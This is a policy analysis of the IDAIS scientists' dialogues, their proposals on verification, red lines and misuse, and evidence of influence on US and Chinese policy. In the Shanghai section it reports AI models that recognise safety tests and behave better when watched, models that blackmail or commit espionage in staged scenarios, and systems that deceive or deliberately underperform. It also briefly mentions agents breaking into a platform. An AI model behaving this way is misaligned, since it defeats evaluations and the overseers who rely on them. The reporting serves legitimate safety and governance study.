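Both proposals fail if nobody can check whether a developer or a government is telling the truth. The third proposal would pay for research into ways to do so, through a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds.

The funds would grow to a "significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. This is vaguer than the one-third share that the Ditchley and Beijing signatories had wanted, but independent funds would control the money, whereas developers could have met the earlier target by paying their own staff. The statement's summary says that governments and philanthropists should fund the research, to keep it independent, but the detailed section adds companies. A fund that relied on the companies whose claims it was meant to check would need strong protection from their influence.

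The research would first help governments check a developer's test results and confirm that the safeguards in its safety case exist. Later it might allow states to check one another, including whether each had declared its large training runs. Companies will not want to hand over their models, and governments will not want to reveal what their data centres are used for. The signatories therefore asked for "privacy-preserving" methods, which let an inspector confirm a claim while learning little else. For example, a chip might keep a tamper-proof record of how much computing it had done. An inspector could then confirm that no training run had exceeded a declared size, without seeing the data or the model.

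Besides mechanisms built into chips, the signatories mentioned independent audits and software that records what a system has done. They wanted researchers from different countries to develop these methods together and try to break them, since neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to trust a device that only the other side has examined. They noted that trusted verification had allowed states to reach agreements during earlier periods of tension. They did not say who would run the funds, how much each donor would pay or which methods should come first.

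### Shanghai, July 2025: evidence from existing systems

The fourth dialogue ran from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference, China's main AI event. SAIF's partners were Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao heads. Earlier statements had mainly concerned future dangers, but this time the signatories wrote that some current systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. That is, the systems can do this and, at least in some circumstances, tend to. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed, thought that much of the statement echoed earlier ones but that this claim suggested greater urgency.

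According to IDAIS, the signatories supported the claim with several examples and case studies of current systems. Research from around that time shows what such evidence looks like, though the signatories may not have relied on it. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that during standard safety tests, a widely used reasoning model occasionally recognised without any hint that it was being tested, and then behaved more safely. One of the researchers, Xudong Pan, signed the Shanghai statement. The finding complicates the Venice framework, because a developer could honestly report good test results and still be wrong about how its model would behave in use.

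Anthropic had tested leading models in staged scenarios and found that some took harmful actions, including blackmail and corporate espionage. It has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour in the original blackmail tests, but it found other worrying behaviour in later simulations. Staged scenarios show that a model will do such things under some conditions, but they do not measure how often those conditions occur in ordinary use.

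The signatories made three requests. The first was for developers to provide safety assurance through rigorous evaluations, attempts by testers to provoke dangerous behaviour, and monitoring before and after release. This request largely repeated the Venice framework.

The second was for "global verifiable red lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. These lines would cover actions that AI must never take, whereas several of the Beijing lines had limited what a system is able to do. Inspectors can check records for a forbidden action more easily than they can prove that a model lacks an ability, but they would find the action only after it had happened.

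The third request was for research into systems that are safe by design, meaning that developers build safety in from the start rather than adding it to a finished model. If this worked, it would reduce the need for tests that a model can recognise, but it was still a research aim, and regulators could not yet require it.

Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, described the Shanghai statement in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* as the first global call to keep AI under human control, but the Ditchley signatories had warned of losing control almost two years earlier. The makeup of the signatories was newer. Two of the 32 worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute that, according to Concordia AI, has an important role in safety testing and technical standards. People in such posts could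 help turn a red line into a test.

### London, April 2026: attacks by people using AI

SAIF and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, held the fifth dialogue at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The discussion now focused on how people might misuse AI, especially for cyberattacks and biological attacks.

Events that month help explain the choice. On 7 April Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). Eight days later two British ministers, Kendall and Jarvis, warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that AI models were becoming capable of work that had previously required rare expertise.

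The signatories also forecast that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year. They considered some damage likely but thought urgent action could still keep it from harming society as a whole. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in both languages.

TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* is compatible with the London forecast, although it seems to point the other way. It covers the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which found that AI could help with many steps of an attack but could not reliably carry out a long one alone. The London forecast is about people using AI, and a criminal who can correct the model's mistakes does not need it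 to work alone. The forecast runs until April 2027, and even then it will be hard to score because the signatories did not say which state-level capabilities they meant or how little skill counts as "minimal".

Their advice was more practical than in earlier statements. On cyberattacks, they asked governments and developers to agree on levels of AI capability that would trigger compulsory testing and, where necessary, a delayed release. They wanted a legal agreement to back this, not only voluntary promises. Trusted defenders would get early access to the most capable models so they could fix weaknesses first, and other users might have to prove their identity. Governments would also share warnings of attacks and pay to replace old, vulnerable software.

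On biology, the signatories wrote that in two years the leading AI systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them in tasks such as planning experiments and solving laboratory problems. By mid-2025 AI could also help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work, which is still far from making a weapon unaided. The signatories wanted governments to coordinate compulsory rules requiring companies that make custom DNA and other genetic material to screen their orders. They also proposed tiered oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. For open models they suggested removing the most dangerous biological information from the training data, but warned that this would only slow its spread.

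The London text does not mention red lines or safety cases. Its cyber thresholds resemble the early-warning thresholds from Venice, but the developer no longer has to prove that a model is safe. It says the cyber threat should serve as a warning of wider risks, and mentions loss of control only as one of them. The change of subject is only partial, because the Ditchley signatories had already warned, in the text that CHAI published, that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction and that users could easily bypass its safety filters.

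The two official versions also give different figures for the stakes. The English text refers to "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese text refers to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Neither version explains its figures. The discrepancy is a careless mistake in a document meant to show that scientists from both countries agree.

### The five statements compared

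| Dialogue | Main risk | Main addressees | How specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley 2023 | Misuse and loss of human control | Governments and developers | A numerical target for safety spending, but no named red lines |
| Beijing 2024 | Systems that cross five red lines | Governments and developers | Names the lines but leaves key terms undefined |
| Venice 2024 | Catastrophe from misuse or loss of control | Mainly governments, which would place duties on developers | Detailed procedure, with loss of market access as a possible penalty, but no actual thresholds |
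| Shanghai 2025 | Deception and loss of control | Developers and the international community | Cites existing systems; the requests remain broad |
| London 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by people using AI | Governments, especially the US and China, and developers | Practical measures and a one-year forecast, but no numerical thresholds |

Venice gives the fullest account of how enforcement might work, while London has the measures a government could adopt soonest. Many of the London measures, such as repairing old software or screening orders for genetic material, do not require the US and China to trust each other, unlike the Venice plan for states to check one another's claims.

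### Funding of the later meetings

No known grant links Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving to the Shanghai or London meeting. Some of the money from Open Philanthropy's two grants, both listed under December 2023, could have lasted until 2025, but no published account shows how SAIF spent it. The grants more plausibly helped pay for the Venice meeting, nine months after that date, though the records do not show this either.

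SAIF had other funding for the later dialogues, including grants from the Packard Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund specifically for IDAIS. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the London co-hosts but no funder, and the IDAIS summary of Shanghai lists only partners.

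## What the dialogues influenced: the evidence and the objections

### The funder's own assessment

Open Philanthropy has published very little about what its grants to SAIF achieved. In the March 2024 review that mentions the first dialogue, held at Ditchley, Berger wrote that the organisation's funding had played a "sometimes modest" role in some of the most important developments of 2023. He was describing a list that included a malaria vaccine and a US Supreme Court ruling on farm animals, so the phrase does not show how much he thought the funding had mattered to the dialogue. He did not claim that the dialogue had affected any government.

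Two more dialogues took place in 2024, but Open Philanthropy mentioned neither in its March 2025 review, which described that year's progress on AI policy as "disappointing". The review did list a similar project among the year's highlights: the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which worked with more than 30 scientists to warn about a dangerous kind of synthetic bacteria and produced an article in *Science* and a 300-page technical report. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) summarised the grantmaker's biggest successes since its founding and did not include the dialogues among them.

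This silence is only weak evidence of failure, since the funder supports hundreds of projects a year and names only a few. But no fuller evaluation of the SAIF grants is known, and the funder has never publicly claimed that the dialogues changed a policy. Any case for the dialogues' counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them, has to rest on other evidence.

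### Access to officials and reuse of the statements

Access is the easiest kind of influence to show, because Chinese officials attended the second day in Beijing and a former president of Ireland signed in Venice. But the Chinese participants may not have needed the dialogues to reach their own government. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources, describes Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying as experts who already had strong government ties. All three are IDAIS signatories. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and Xi Jinping has publicly praised Yao's scientific work. SAIF could still offer them foreign colleagues and a joint text.

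The study is about the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted its launch in Paris in February 2025. The launch document calls for "scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" and for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. Both ideas had appeared in the Venice statement five months earlier. The document does not name IDAIS, though it mentions "various consensuses formed within the scientific community". Its Chinese version calls for early warning of dangerous systems but leaves out the thresholds.

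IDAIS probably contributed to this wording, given who organised the event. But people repeating their own ideas in a new setting is much weaker evidence of influence than officials or strangers adopting them. The influence may also have gone the other way. According to Singer and colleagues, Xue led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good. It came out in July 2024, two months before the Venice signatories used the same phrase as their title.

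### Chinese policy that resembles the statements

Chinese authorities have often used language that an IDAIS signatory would welcome. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit concerned with extreme AI risk, collects many examples. In July 2026 Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems and for measures to "forestall loss of control". Two months later China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI warned of systems that improve themselves, deceive people and deliberately underperform in tests. These concerns are close to the Beijing red lines on self-improvement and deception.

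The memo does not mention IDAIS, and some of its evidence suggests that Beijing's interest came first. In July 2023, three months before Ditchley, China's ambassador to the United Nations said that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In 2021, China's science ministry had called for AI always to remain under human control, in principles written by an advisory body that Xue chaired. The later statements are more specific, but by then AI companies had published their own findings about deceptive models, and the standards body discussed such reports.

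Singer and colleagues give IDAIS a small part in explaining the creation of CnAISDA. They list the Ditchley statement among several early signs that Chinese experts were taking catastrophic risks seriously. But they trace the association's international origins to the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced their own institutes and gave Chinese experts something to match. They think Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. As of June 2025, the association had no visible staff or budget of its own and did not appear to test models. They considered its influence on domestic policy unproven.

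Their study has some ties to the dialogues. Guest had written the 2023 advice to organisers with SAIF's Fynn Heide, and the president of the Carnegie Endowment, which published the study, had signed the Venice statement. If these ties affected the study, it more likely overstates the role of IDAIS than understates it.

The evidence also comes almost entirely from China, although the dialogues were meant to influence both sides. US policy moved away from the dialogues' aims for a time. President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and the following month Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. There is no evidence that three consensus statements had slowed this change.

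### From the Beijing red lines to the Global Call

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, announced at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, is the clearest case of people reusing an IDAIS statement. More than 200 prominent people, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed it, asking governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. One of the three organisations behind it was CHAI, which had helped run the Ditchley meeting.

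The Call does not list the red lines, but its organisers published examples. One would forbid AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. This is very close to the first Beijing line, and the organisers credit it to a consensus statement by AI scientists. Another example, on weapons of mass destruction, refers to the biological and chemical weapons conventions, as the Beijing list does. Others, such as bans on mass surveillance and on letting AI control nuclear weapons, have no counterpart in the Beijing list.

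The dates, people and wording all support a connection. Eighteen months after the Beijing meeting, its red lines had reached a much larger group, including politicians and Nobel laureates from outside computer science. But some of the same scientists took part in both the dialogues and the later appeal, so they might well have launched a similar appeal if IDAIS had never existed.

Governments and companies had meanwhile been setting their own limits. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. That November, according to MIRI, Xi publicly agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The Call's nuclear example therefore owes more to official diplomacy than to the scientists' list. By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the Call demanded, so the Call, and IDAIS through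 it, has so far had little influence on policy.

### From emergency preparedness to the US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported after Xi's state visit to the United States. The agreement resembles part of the Venice plan for emergencies. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ slightly, with the Americans promising the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese "in" November. It is not known whether the meeting took place.

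The channel is much more modest than the Venice proposal for national emergency authorities under an international body. Both reflect the idea that officials should know whom to call before something goes wrong. Governments have had crisis hotlines since the Cold War, so diplomats could have had this idea without AI scientists.

The closest thing to a documented link is an article from three and a half weeks before the agreement. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Fu Ying's research centre, Tsinghua CISS, suggested that the two governments begin with designated contact points for AI emergencies (Xiao, 2026). The article names IDAIS as one of the places where experts were already discussing many of the technical issues around AI misuse. But it does not credit IDAIS with the idea of contact points, and it argues that the main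 obstacles to official progress were political, which meetings of scientists can do little about.

The incident channel seems to have been an American proposal. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced it on 20 September after meeting China's vice premier. He did not explain how it would work or where the idea came from.

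Several other explanations are at least as good. The most obvious is that AI had become more dangerous. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed US officials into opening talks, and ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* likewise connects the model to AI safety's return to the agenda before the two presidents met in May 2026. The London dialogue took place between the model's announcement and that summit, and the scientists there were probably reacting to the same event as the officials, so the timing alone is not good evidence that the dialogue influenced the talks. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which gave both governments an example of the kind of incident they might need to discuss.

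According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the first official dialogue on AI between the US and Chinese governments, in Geneva in May 2024, made no meaningful progress. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the US to lift its export controls. Two IDAIS meetings had taken place by then, but they had evidently not given the delegations a common agenda.

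IDAIS was one of several unofficial channels. Tsinghua CISS had held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security for years. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, members of a US non-profit describe presenting their own work on loss of control in Shanghai and Beijing before the May summit. Even if unofficial meetings helped prepare the ground, the public record doesn't show how much IDAIS contributed.

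The channel may also achieve little. Lim and Kok point out that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that responsibility for advanced AI is scattered across many agencies in both countries. On the American side, no single institution is clearly in charge of testing models or negotiating with China about them.

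### Whether the participants can move anyone

Sceptics could object that organisers who choose their guests can be fairly sure of agreement. The signatures show that some prominent Chinese scientists share Western fears, but not how many of their colleagues do. However, the participants disagree on some issues. In February 2025, Fu Ying publicly challenged Bengio's warnings about open-source AI and argued that openness makes problems easier to find. Their disagreement makes the points they agree on more informative, but it also shows how much a consensus statement can leave out.

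Another objection is that the statements are not binding. The usual reply is that informal agreement can shape what companies and governments later accept. Singer and colleagues make a version of this argument when they describe how safety ideas from abroad spread through Chinese institutions. They cite voluntary safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

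Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and the company joined the Seoul commitments two months later. The founder of 01.AI met the scientists on the second day in Beijing, and 01.AI joined the commitments in 2025. The meeting may have encouraged both companies to join, or companies already open to such commitments may have been more willing to attend. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in late 2025 that none of the Chinese companies had fulfilled the Seoul commitments.

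The most serious doubt is whether the Chinese scientists can influence their government. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described China's leaders as "acutely concerned" about falling further behind the United States, and that concern has lasted. In September 2026, while prominent figures in the American industry were calling for slower development, Lim and Kok reported that Beijing said it took safety seriously but objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. The Chinese version of CnAISDA's name reflects the same priorities by putting "development" before "safety", the reverse of the English order.

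The Communist Party's leadership did move somewhat closer to the scientists' concerns. In April 2025 the Politburo, its top decision-making group, held a study session on AI and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Singer and colleagues thought the experts around CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership. That is plausible, but emergency systems do not require China to slow down, whereas a red line might. The scientists have probably had more influence over how China's leaders talk about risk than over how fast the country builds AI.

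### Whether talking helps a rival

Some American analysts distrust Chinese statements about AI safety altogether. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) argues that China's system of AI governance is a tool of political control and that Beijing disguises this abroad by leaving terms such as "AI safety" undefined. On that view, a shared statement could make it seem that the two sides mean the same thing when they don't. The US government is also suspicious of some Chinese participants' institutions. By June 2025 it had put BAAI, which co-hosted the Beijing dialogue, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist.

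The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) is more personal. It attacks Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, who have both signed IDAIS statements, as regular voices in Chinese state media. But it was aimed at a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the US Capitol in April 2026, not at IDAIS. The institute also campaigns for more American computing infrastructure, which Sanders wanted to restrict. Remler's argument is likewise about the Chinese government and its AI systems, not these meetings.

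No prominent critic is known to have publicly argued against IDAIS itself. Zeng, Guan and colleagues came closest when they called the Beijing red lines ad hoc in a paper, but they wanted a better list and did not oppose the dialogues. The lack of critics may simply mean that few people outside the field have paid attention.

A more practical danger is that participants will pass on useful technical knowledge. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concedes that learning to test for a dangerous capability can be close to learning to build it. It still considers such exchanges "delicate but doable", and suggests using unofficial talks for the less sensitive subjects. IDAIS has published broad policy proposals, which carry little of this risk, though outsiders cannot know what participants said in private.

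The case for accepting some risk is that talks can serve American security. Steve Kelly, a former White House cybersecurity official, and two colleagues argued in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026) for building contacts before an emergency. Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl, who had worked on China and defence policy in earlier administrations, also supported official talks on AI in 2024. A dangerous model can do harm in the United States wherever its developer is based, so Americans have reason to want Chinese developers to test their systems well. Other former officials doubt, especially after Geneva, that official talks accomplish anything. This objection applies less directly to talks between scientists, who have no export controls to bargain over.

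### Whether one funder has too much influence

Open Philanthropy supplied a large share of SAIF's early money and has also funded much of the wider field that studies AI risk. Berger replied to the general charge of undue influence by pointing out that Open Philanthropy's grantees disagree "profoundly" about how likely catastrophic risks are and how to deal with them. He cited two groups of researchers who had reached different conclusions about whether language models make it easier to develop dangerous pathogens.

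Remler's report supports him to some extent. Coefficient Giving paid for it, although Remler's distrust of Chinese AI governance is hard to reconcile with the hopes behind IDAIS. A funder that wanted only one view of China would not have funded this report. There is also no public sign that Open Philanthropy shaped the consensus statements, and the later ones appeared after SAIF had found other donors.

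But a variety of grantees does not solve the problem of evaluation, because few of the people who know enough to judge the dialogues are independent of both the organisers and their largest known funder. Guest, for example, who helped write the CnAISDA study, worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which also received money from Open Philanthropy, though this does not make the study wrong.
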